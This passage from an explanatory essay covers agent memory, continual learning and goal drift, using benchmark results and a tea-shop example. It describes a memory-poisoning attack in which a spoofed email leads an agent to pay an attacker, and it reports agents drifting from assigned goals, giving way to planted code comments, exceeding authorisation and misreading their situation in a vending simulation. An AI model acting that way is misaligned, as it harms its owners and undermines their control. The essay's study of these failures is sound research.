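Overwriting is safer for the reader, but the agent has to recognise that two notes describe the same fact. This is easy if they use the same name. A program that matched exact names found the current version 97% of the time, but its score fell to 17% when later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The score for matching by similarity fell from 86% to 51%. The shop's notes could cause the same problem, since they might call the supplier by its company name, "the wholesaler" and "the tea people". Without a ready-made list of short names, the best method scored 83%. It worked out which person or organisation was meant both when saving a statement and when answering a question.

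Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 facts, with Qwen answering from what they retrieved. Graphiti correctly marked most of the outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. The answers were right 59% of the time, and 89% when Murshed made the search put valid facts first. ERASE, a method that Murshed rebuilt from its published description, asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98% of the answers were correct. Qwen sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13% of the facts the search then found no version at all.

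The models in these tests are weaker than the ones in current products, and the statements follow templates, so the percentages probably don't apply to commercial agents. The Graphiti result, however, doesn't depend much on the model. Developers can build a mechanism for handling outdated facts and then fail to connect it to the search.

### When nobody says that the old fact is wrong

In StaleBench, old and new statements give different answers to the same question. Real messages are often less direct. The supplier didn't write "we no longer deliver on Tuesdays" or mention that the owner's nephew comes in on Tuesdays to unpack the boxes, so someone has to work out that his shift should move too.

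Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models can do this. (STALE and StaleBench are separate benchmarks.) They built 400 scenarios in which a later remark quietly makes an earlier one out of date. In half of them, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the others, the change has a knock-on effect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers hid the two remarks among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three kinds of question. For the tea shop, they would be:

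- "Does the supplier still deliver on Tuesdays?"
- "Since the tea comes on Tuesday, can you write a reminder for the staff?"
- "Can you plan next week's shifts?"

The best existing model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. The table also includes CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built. In each cell, the first figure is for changes to the same thing and the second is for knock-on effects.

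| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92%, 69% | 35%, 9% | 91%, 89% |
| Assumes the old fact | 30%, 14% | 2%, 2% | 78%, 75% |
| Needs the new fact but mentions neither | 71%, 55% | 29%, 17% | 32%, 43% |

Gemini usually recognized that a fact was out of date when someone asked about it, but still accepted the fact when a question assumed it was true. The last row matters most for an agent that works alone, because nobody is there to ask whether the delivery day has changed.

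Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search returned the matching old memory in its top three results 60.5% of the time, but the system marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating. On the questions that needed the new fact without mentioning it, the search found the new evidence 68% of the time. Even when it did, 79% of the agent's answers were wrong.

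When new information arrives, CUPMem has a model check which older memories it affects, directly or indirectly, and mark each of those as current, outdated or uncertain. This raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the advantage this gave it over Gemini comes from questions that assume the old fact is still true. On questions like the one about planning shifts, Gemini without CUPMem did better. It would be interesting to see Gemini tested with CUPMem.

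I would expect some of these scores to understate what a sensible assistant can do.

 

If the owner says that the tea comes on Tuesday, that statement is the newest evidence, and the supplier may have changed back. The best reply would mention the email and ask whether Tuesday is right. A few of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry heatwave. The model is expected to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do much better. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), a follow-up, works on repairing an agent's responses, but it claims success only in the settings it studied and doesn't offer a general method for updating memory.

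### Whether memory systems help at all

Early benchmarks for long-term memory, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mostly tested whether a system could recall something from an old conversation. Newer ones test whether memory improves later work. MemoryArena, for example, uses connected tasks in which the results of earlier sessions should change what the agent does next.

Results for elaborate memory designs have been rather discouraging. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Asawa and colleagues in which simply putting recent history in the prompt beat several purpose-built memory systems. Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model continually rewrite and condense its memories. This helped at first, but with continued rewriting the agent did worse than it had with no memory. In Wolff and Bennati's comparison of commercial systems, plain retrieval matched the best accuracy at less than an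 eighth of the cost of the heaviest system.

STALE fits this pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, LightMem scored 17.8%, but the other four existing systems scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below the model on its own. The plain model had an advantage, however, because it could read almost the whole history directly. An agent with 130 million tokens of past thoughts can't do that. If a tea shop's agent has room for 200 nights of notes, a dated file of them may be all the memory it needs.

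### Deleting a memory

Suppose a former employee asks the shop to delete a note about her health. The agent removes it from the file, but the information may survive in the transcript, a summary, the vector database and a rule about who can lift heavy boxes. According to Ding and colleagues, many systems delete only one of these copies. Others lower the rank of unused memories in searches, so the right question can still retrieve them. Ding and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues (2026) in which supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when somebody asked for it indirectly or under another name.

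To delete a note completely, the system needs a record of which memories were derived from it. It can then remove those memories and rebuild whatever is still valid without the note. This is impossible if a summary combines 50 notes without listing them. However, a permanent log of where every fact came from also makes information harder to erase, even though it is useful for checking the agent's work.

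### False and planted memories

The same record of sources, which engineers call provenance, helps an agent judge what to believe. An agent can create a false memory by itself. If the supplier's website is down for an hour and an order fails, the agent might write "the supplier no longer sells Earl Grey". In a later run, the agent reads this as fact, and if it stops trying to order Earl Grey, it will never find out that it was wrong.

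An attacker can also plant a memory without access to the model or the database. Suppose someone emails the shop, pretending to be the supplier, and asks it to use a new bank account for future payments. The agent saves the new details in a note. Three weeks later, in another run, the agent reads the note and pays the attacker. A filter that checks incoming messages on the day of the payment won't find anything suspicious, because the harmful text is already in the agent's own memory. Compaction can make this worse by shortening "an unverified email gave new bank details" to "the supplier's bank details are as follows".

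Ding and colleagues describe one defence that attaches a tamper-proof record of origin to each memory and uses it to limit what the memory can authorise. The agent could then use a note based on an unverified email as a reason to ask the owner about the new account, but not as authority to make a payment. This protects the shop only if the record of origin is correct.

After an attack, deleting the planted note doesn't bring back the money. The owner also needs to know which payments and other decisions relied on the note. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them, while 66 deal with forgetting and only 27 describe any way to reverse decisions based on a bad memory. These counts show what researchers have studied, not how often agents fail. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on deletion and reversal, so their search method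 probably doesn't fully explain the shortage. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires.

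## Learning after training has ended

An agent could remember every fact correctly and still be no better at its job after a year than in its first week. The tea shop's agent can keep a note that deliveries come on Fridays without getting better at ordering. It has become better at ordering if it buys far too much Assam in March, slightly too much in June and about the right amount by autumn, and then also orders sensibly for a tea the shop has never sold. Researchers call this improvement continual learning, provided that the system also keeps the abilities it already had.

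The two overlap, because noting a fact such as "sales double in the week before Mother's Day" improves the orders. But an experienced shopkeeper who has seen hundreds of orders judges a new one partly by feel, and may not be able to write down how.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, comes with a formula that covers both ways for an agent to learn:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

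Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for what the harness has stored, *e* for new experience, and U for the procedure that uses *e* to change θ or *s*. If the weights are frozen, U can change only *s*, so everything the agent learns has to be stored as notes, examples or other material.

### Why developers freeze the weights

Training gave the model its abilities by adjusting its weights, so it seems natural to keep adjusting them after every order. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network could already do. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to produce it. The model predicts how long a delivery will take:

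days = a + b × (1 for tea, 0 for anything else)

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, the model correctly predicts ten days for tea. The shop then starts selling mugs, which arrive in two days, and the developer trains the model on mug deliveries alone. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Since *b* doesn't affect the prediction for mugs, only *a* changes, falling gradually from 5 to 2. The model now predicts mug deliveries correctly, but its prediction for tea has dropped to 2 + 5 = 7 days, so an agent that relied on it would order the Earl Grey three days late.

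Training on a mixture of tea and mug deliveries would find the weights *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, which fit both products. Mixing in old examples is called replay. Researchers described the forgetting problem in 1989 and developed several remedies for larger networks in 2016 and 2017, including replay and penalties for changing weights that matter to old tasks. But a language model has billions of shared weights and a very wide range of abilities, so a developer can replay only a small sample of what the model has learned.

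The shop also gives the agent very little to learn from. At two orders a week, the agent has about a hundred results after a year, and they are noisy. If the Assam sells out, the order may have been too small, or a coach party may have stopped for tea. Reinforcement learning relies on comparing many attempts at the same task, but the shop can't repeat the same week with a different order.

If one customer's corrections changed the shared weights, they could also affect other customers. For example, a model that a shop had taught to round orders up to the next full box might wrongly round up a law firm's bills. A separate copy of the model for every customer would avoid this, but it would take a lot of storage and make it harder for servers to process many customers' requests together.

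Finally, changing the weights can affect any behaviour, including whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so the developer has to test each new version again. A company that updated a separate model for each of a million customers every night would have a million new models to test each day. Notes can also change an agent's behaviour, but the owner can at least read them.

### Learning with frozen weights

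Developers have several substitutes, most of which leave the original weights alone:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the context | Earlier jobs and their results | A longer prompt |
| Written lessons | A record of a failed attempt | A few sentences of advice |
| Stored skills | A successful attempt | Reusable instructions or code |
| Per-user adapter | One user's examples or corrections | A small file of extra weights |
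| Weight updates during use | New text or experience | A changed model |

The simplest way for a model to learn after training is from examples in its context. The harness gives the model last month's orders, the weather and the number of tins left over, and the model picks up the pattern while it reads. The improvement lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much this helps. Each system did a series of related jobs with its earlier experience available, then did the same jobs without it. The researchers calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

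gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%. In one series, the agent answered 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure column names. Prices were in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that learned these conventions could answer later questions with fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the researchers renamed the tables, so some of what the agent had learned became wrong.

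The best system simply kept the whole history in the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gained an average of 25.4% across six kinds of work. It learned most in predicting sales and monitoring radio signals, and very little in poker, software work or medical studies. Agents often stuck with an early belief even after feedback showed it was wrong. Much of the measured gain came from remembering facts, such as the columns in a database, which raises the score but doesn't necessarily make the agent a better analyst.

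### Lessons and skills

In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model responds to a failed attempt by writing down what went wrong and what to do differently. These notes are added to the prompt for the next attempt. If the shop's agent ordered the wrong size of Earl Grey, the notes might include "check the last invoice before choosing a size". This works only if the model identifies the real cause.

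The 2026 results for this approach are mixed. When Asawa and colleagues gave some agents a notepad to update as they worked, instead of the full history, the gain fell from 25.4% to 18.2% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 7.8% with GPT-5.4. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost of giving GPT-5.4 the plain history. But Sonnet with a notepad was the best at carrying knowledge over when a task changed, which is closer to skill than to recall.

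One memory system that Asawa and colleagues tested, Mem0, did keep up with plain history. It extracts and retrieves memories automatically, and with GPT-5.4 its gain was 20.2%, against 20.1% for plain history, at almost the same cost.

A good way to test a lesson is to compare it with an irrelevant one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with agents that built forecasting models for energy data. The agents wrote cards recording what they had learned, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it applied. Before each new task, an agent got cards from earlier tasks in the series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final results by similar amounts, perhaps because both sets contained useful general advice about running experiments. However,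 the experiment covered only one short series, and relevant cards did improve the first solution for three of the four models.

Voyager, another system from 2023, stored skills instead of advice. It used GPT-4 to write programs that played the video game Minecraft, and when a program did something new, such as make a tool, Voyager saved it so that later programs could reuse it. Today's skills are often documents with instructions, sometimes with code. The shop's agent might save a procedure for comparing an order with the last invoice, then use it with a new supplier.

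Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, tested whether such libraries help. Agents did 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, and got feedback after every task. In a comparison covering two models and three of the fields, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

- 0.469 when the agent started afresh for each task
- 0.585 when it kept its earlier work and the feedback
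- 0.582 when it could also write and revise skills

Experience helped, but the skill library added no further benefit on average. The library helped on tasks with one exact answer, but agents without it usually did better on open-ended tasks, perhaps because a stored procedure can lead an agent to reuse an old solution that doesn't fit.

On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% correct, with or without a library. I doubt it learned that much medicine from 100 tasks. It may mostly have learned what form the answers should take.

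Saving more skills didn't mean learning more either. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, built a bigger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often, because it tended to save narrow procedures for single tasks. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of generating skills on 20 tasks. Every method beat having no skills, but none was consistently best, and stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. The gains came mainly on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow. Stock-keeping is one such task, so stored skills would probably work well in a tea shop.

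### Changing the weights after all

A per-user adapter is a compromise between notes and full retraining. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones on a single user's examples. In a common design, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix W inside the model:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter for W needs only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. For each request, the server loads the adapter of the customer that sent it, either the shop or the law firm.

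Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, which limits the damage from forgetting. But the model can still lose abilities while the adapter is in use, so someone has to test the two together. An adapter also can't make up for a lack of good examples, such as when the only training data is a hundred noisy orders.

Other methods change weights while the model is working. In test-time training, the system trains on the text it has just received, for example by predicting each next word of a long document, and adjusts some weights before it answers. This is continual learning only if the system keeps useful changes for later work, because a system that discards them after each document has to learn the same things again.

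In 2025, Zweiger and colleagues introduced self-adapting language models, which write their own training material. Given the supplier's new terms, such a model might list their consequences and then train on the list. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when training on its material improves its answers. In the experiments, later updates still damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones, so the method doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting.

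Nested learning, a 2025 proposal from Google researchers, aims to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. The fast parts can absorb recent events while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. A developer would have to train a new network built this way.

It's hard to say how these methods compare with notes and long prompts on real jobs. Asawa and colleagues, *Continual Learning Exam*, and Qin and colleagues all tested only agents with frozen weights. The disappointing results are evidence about notes and long prompts, and don't show whether weight updates would do better.

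### Doing the same kind of job again

Qin and colleagues came closest to testing whether an agent improves with practice. Five agents built machine-learning models in series of three to five related tasks and had 30 minutes for most tasks. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and another started each task without them.

The researchers compared the copies in two ways. The search score averages the quality of the best solution so far over the whole 30 minutes, so an agent does well by finding good solutions early. The final score counts only the solution that the agent chose to submit. The table gives the advantage of the copy that kept its experience, in points on a 100-point scale:

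| Agent's model | Search score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly ended up with better work. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way to the deadline, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution, experience did not make any agent better at improving it.

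In the tea shop, this would be like an assistant who finishes the order by nine instead of noon but orders no more accurately. That's still useful, especially when time is short or computation is expensive. The strongest models may also have had less to gain, since they did well without experience. Because the researchers ran most comparisons only once, the differences of less than a point are probably noise.

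*Continual Learning Exam* has longer and more realistic tasks. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, where what it has found so far is useful. One task involves maintaining an old computer chip design. The agent first lists the available bug fixes, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and finally writes warnings for customers.

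The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels when it had one attempt at each. With feedback on a failed attempt and a second try, it passed 47.7%, and it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Strict scoring lowers these figures. A submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and an agent that fails a level automatically fails the rest of the task. Of the later levels it reached, Opus 5 passed between 66% and 85% at each stage.

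The benchmark's developers also didn't test the agents with their experience erased between tasks, a comparison they acknowledge is needed to measure how much knowledge from earlier tasks helped. The difference between one attempt and two doesn't measure this either, because an agent might succeed on a second try without learning anything that helps later. The scores therefore measure how well agents do connected professional work, but not how much they learn from it.

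### Can an agent become a good employee without this?

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), is the best-known argument that language models can't learn after training. In the full essay, on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than 100 hours trying to get models to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten. His human editors also started with imperfect work, but they noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked, and became extremely good. He couldn't give a model feedback that would produce the same improvement.

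Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No student will learn to play from the instructions, however good they get. He recognises that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, a model would start to suggest good ones, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem, even in programming, where Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

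Andrej Karpathy holds a similar view. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he gave the lack of continual learning as one of several reasons why agents couldn't yet work like employees. He called the problems "tractable" but "still difficult".

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that people mostly learn on the job by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considered these differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), with a little reinforcement learning, would probably handle Patel's podcast work, but that companies hadn't made this easy to use. For many jobs, he thought, agents were failing for other reasons,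 such as getting confused, so better learning wouldn't have helped much yet.

A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, suggested that developers could come close to learning on the job by retraining models often, adding new data from real jobs every week and eventually every day. He expected this to be clumsy at first and gave a 50% chance of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028. Patel gave the same odds for 2032. Patel's test was whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human would.

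Frequent retraining would work best for knowledge that many customers share, such as how to use a popular supplier's website. The model would still need a note or an adapter to learn that one owner hates running out of Assam but doesn't mind running out of Lady Grey.

According to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a repost of his essay, AI companies were paying for special environments to train models in skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel also argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that if they weren't, AGI wasn't imminent. But a company that expects models to learn on the job soon could still sensibly train them in these skills first. It has to teach a model Excel only once for every copy to be able to use it, which is much cheaper than having a million copies learn it separately at work.

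In the 2026 experiments, agents with frozen weights improved when they kept their earlier work and feedback, so the saxophone comparison is too pessimistic about text. But Patel's complaint about summaries looks right, since agents generally learned less from their own notes than from the full history, and a full history eventually outgrows the context window. The results from Qin and colleagues also fit his description of a model that starts well but doesn't develop an expert's judgement.

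None of these experiments resembles six months in one job. The longest comparison of agents with and without their earlier experience covered 100 tasks in a row. Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and wrote on Dwarkesh Podcast that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

The dispute matters for the claim that engineering around existing models is enough. An agent may need only notes, skills and perhaps an adapter for a job that depends mainly on facts and repeatable procedures, such as stock-keeping. But if the job depends on judgement that nobody can put into words, developers may need to change the model's weights during use. For designs such as nested learning, they would have to train a new kind of model first.

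## Keeping to a specified goal for weeks

Suppose the tea shop's owner likes the agent's orders and gives it the bigger job of keeping the whole shop profitable. A thermostat stores its goal as a number on a dial, but a language-model agent's goal on a given evening depends on the owner's instructions, the plans saved from earlier runs, and the dispositions that training built into the model's weights.

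The harness puts the instructions at the start of every call, usually in the system prompt, which developers train models to prioritize over later messages. The plans are stored in files. Ding and colleagues describe task ledgers, which list an agent's open commitments, and warn that old records like these can steer new actions without anyone re-examining them. The rest of the agent's guidance comes from training, so a recent model tends to be helpful and careful with personal data whatever the owner writes.

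These influences can conflict. The owner might want to sell old tea at full price, a plan from March might include a discount on it, and the model might be inclined to warn customers that the tea is past its best.

### From a goal to this evening's work

"Keep the shop profitable" is too general to guide the agent's daily work, so the model has to break it into subgoals. The shop loses money when popular teas run out, so the agent should keep Earl Grey in stock, which means ordering it by Thursday. Each subgoal makes sense only while the one above it does. If the plan file lists "order by Thursday" without the reason, the agent can't tell in a later run when to drop that subgoal.

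Dias Ferreira connects this to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intentions. An intention is stronger than a wish because it limits what someone considers later. An agent that has chosen Thursday doesn't reconsider the choice every evening. But it also has to be able to postpone or drop a commitment when circumstances change.

His example of the assistant with three alerts shows how quickly that can happen. The warning from work comes first, unless the family messages are about a child who is hurt and on the way to hospital. Then the warning can wait or go to a colleague. The user's commitments are the same in both cases, so a fixed ranking of work over family would fail. The model has to work out the order again whenever something happens, and it could make a mistake each time.

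The bigger job also has no natural finishing point. Compare it with a single order:

- "Order 24 caddies" is complete at the first time *t* when the caddies are in the shop.
- "Keep the shop profitable" requires income(*t*) ≥ costs(*t*) in every period *t*, and there is no last period.

When an agent runs a shop, the accounts on any evening can show that it hasn't failed so far, but not that it has finished. A loop that ends when the model stops calling tools therefore suits a task with an endpoint, such as a single order, better than an ongoing one, such as running the shop. The usual solution is to end each run when the evening's work is complete and keep the goal active until the owner withdraws it.

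The period over which an agent measures profit also matters. Buying Christmas stock may make November unprofitable, so an agent that judged itself month by month would order too little. The goal "maximise profit" is harder still, because no amount of profit satisfies it.

### Four ways to fail

An agent can fail to keep to its goal in several ways, even if it remembers every fact about the shop:

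- Goal drift: a few customers keep writing to ask for rare teas, and after two months the agent is stocking mostly rare teas that hardly anyone buys.
- Fixation on a subgoal: the agent builds up a reserve for Christmas and is still adding to it in February.
- Stopping too early: the supplier acknowledges an order, and the agent marks the shelf as restocked and never checks whether the box arrived.
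- Overstepping: the agent signs a two-year contract to get a lower price, although the owner authorised only single orders.

Drift is the hardest failure to catch because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). For example, stocking one rare tea for a loyal customer is, on its own, good service.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has more everyday examples, such as a web agent that stops enforcing "new only" partway through a shopping trip. The condition may have slipped out of the context, or a later subgoal may have displaced it. (The paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, but here the model's weights don't change.)

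### Drift in a stock-trading game

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund or to maximise profit. Each available stock served only one of these goals. The agent then received news articles about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

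The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of available money the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, *b* is the run without pressure and *e* is the run with it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. A negative result counted as zero.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted over 30 simulated quarters when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, had the worst scores on the profit goal. But drift almost disappeared when agents were told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions.

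In a harder version, which resembles the Christmas reserve, the agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money, despite the stronger prompt. Sonnet put its new money into the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. All the models were worse at undoing past purchases than at making correct new ones.

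When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift went away, which suggests that the instruction's growing distance in the transcript wasn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense. The more nonsense there was, the more the agents failed afterwards, apparently because they continued the pattern. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

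If they're right, an agent's history works like a set of examples in the prompt. After 60 evenings of building up a reserve, the transcript contains 60 demonstrations of doing so and one instruction to stop at Christmas.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Within a year, the game had become too easy for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave it to seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted under pressure over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini still did.

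The researchers then had GPT-4o mini play the first 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal, and gave that history to a newer model that took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the history included a change of goal after 32 quarters. The other models typically spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks, the same weakness that Arike and colleagues had found.

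This matters for any agent that keeps running after its model is replaced, because the records passed to the new model may include months of the old model's bad habits. A clean file of facts and current instructions is probably safer to pass on than the full transcript. The experiment is an extreme case, though, since few owners would pass on the complete history of an agent that had visibly gone wrong.

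In another test, the researchers reversed the goal after 15 quarters by editing the system prompt, without sending the agent a message about it. Qwen and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. An owner who changes the goal in the system prompt should therefore also tell the agent.

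Low drift isn't always good behaviour. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients, who could die while they waited, created the pressure to drift. An agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue gets a worse drift score. Most of the newer models followed the instruction fairly well.

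### When training pulls against the instructions

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the influence of training. Their coding agents did 12 programming jobs in a row under a written rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to skip a security check to make the program faster, and the opposite rule required it always to make the check. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice from the legal department.

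The rule stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the agent could always see it. Even so, when the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations of the speed rule at the start to violating it in every run by the ninth job. It didn't drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed its rules almost perfectly without pressure, but also gave way to comments that appealed to privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes abandoned a privacy rule when comments asked for more useful data.

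The first two models seem to have learned in training that security and privacy matter more than speed or convenience, and the comments gave them a reason to act on that priority. Many programmers would agree with the model, since one of the rules required writing passwords directly into the code. But the agent can't easily verify a comment, so someone who could edit the files might invent a security scare to stop it from following a legitimate instruction.

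Saebo and colleagues tested three fairly small models with ten runs of each experiment, and they admit that the rules were somewhat contrived. Violations tended to rise as the jobs went on, so an owner can't assume that an agent that obeys a rule on the first day will still obey it weeks later.

### A vending machine, run by a model

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location, finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and collects the money. The founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the simulation around these tasks because each is easy on its own, so failures should come from the difficulty of keeping going. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages and was scored on the value of its cash and stock at the end.

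| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human, one attempt | $844 | $844 | Still selling on day 67, the last |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet's average beat the human's, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked each product's daily sales and found that weekends were busier. Even then, it showed a mild fixation on a subgoal, as it kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked the machine from its own storeroom.

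Sonnet's shortest run went wrong when the agent read that an order was due, assumed it had arrived, and told its assistant to stock goods that weren't there. The simulation ends if the agent can't pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row, but the agent misremembered the limit as ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent increasingly desperate emails, and announced that it was closing the business. When the fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. It still had most of its money and could have carried on by waiting for the delivery.

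The collapses seem to have started with an ordinary misreading that the agent then built on, rather than with a lack of memory. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the context window filled up and when the agent failed. A larger window wouldn't necessarily have prevented the collapses, which fits the evidence from the trading game that distance from the instructions isn't the main problem.

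### The second version

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and scores only the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a context limit of 69,000 tokens, with tools for notes and reminders. The table combines its scores with those in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and a July 2026 result from TechFeed.

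| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

The original agents used their tools less and less over the months, but the best models now stay active all year. That's strong evidence that newer models are better at keeping a business going, though they're still far from running it well. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, nearly six times Opus 5's balance, but it calculated this figure and didn't measure it with a human player.

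An average also hides how much the runs differ, which was the most worrying result in 2025. That variation matters because an owner with one shop gets only one run. And a final balance doesn't show why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, tries to fix this by scoring the agent's work at individual sites and tracking how its performance changes over time.

### Keeping the goal too well

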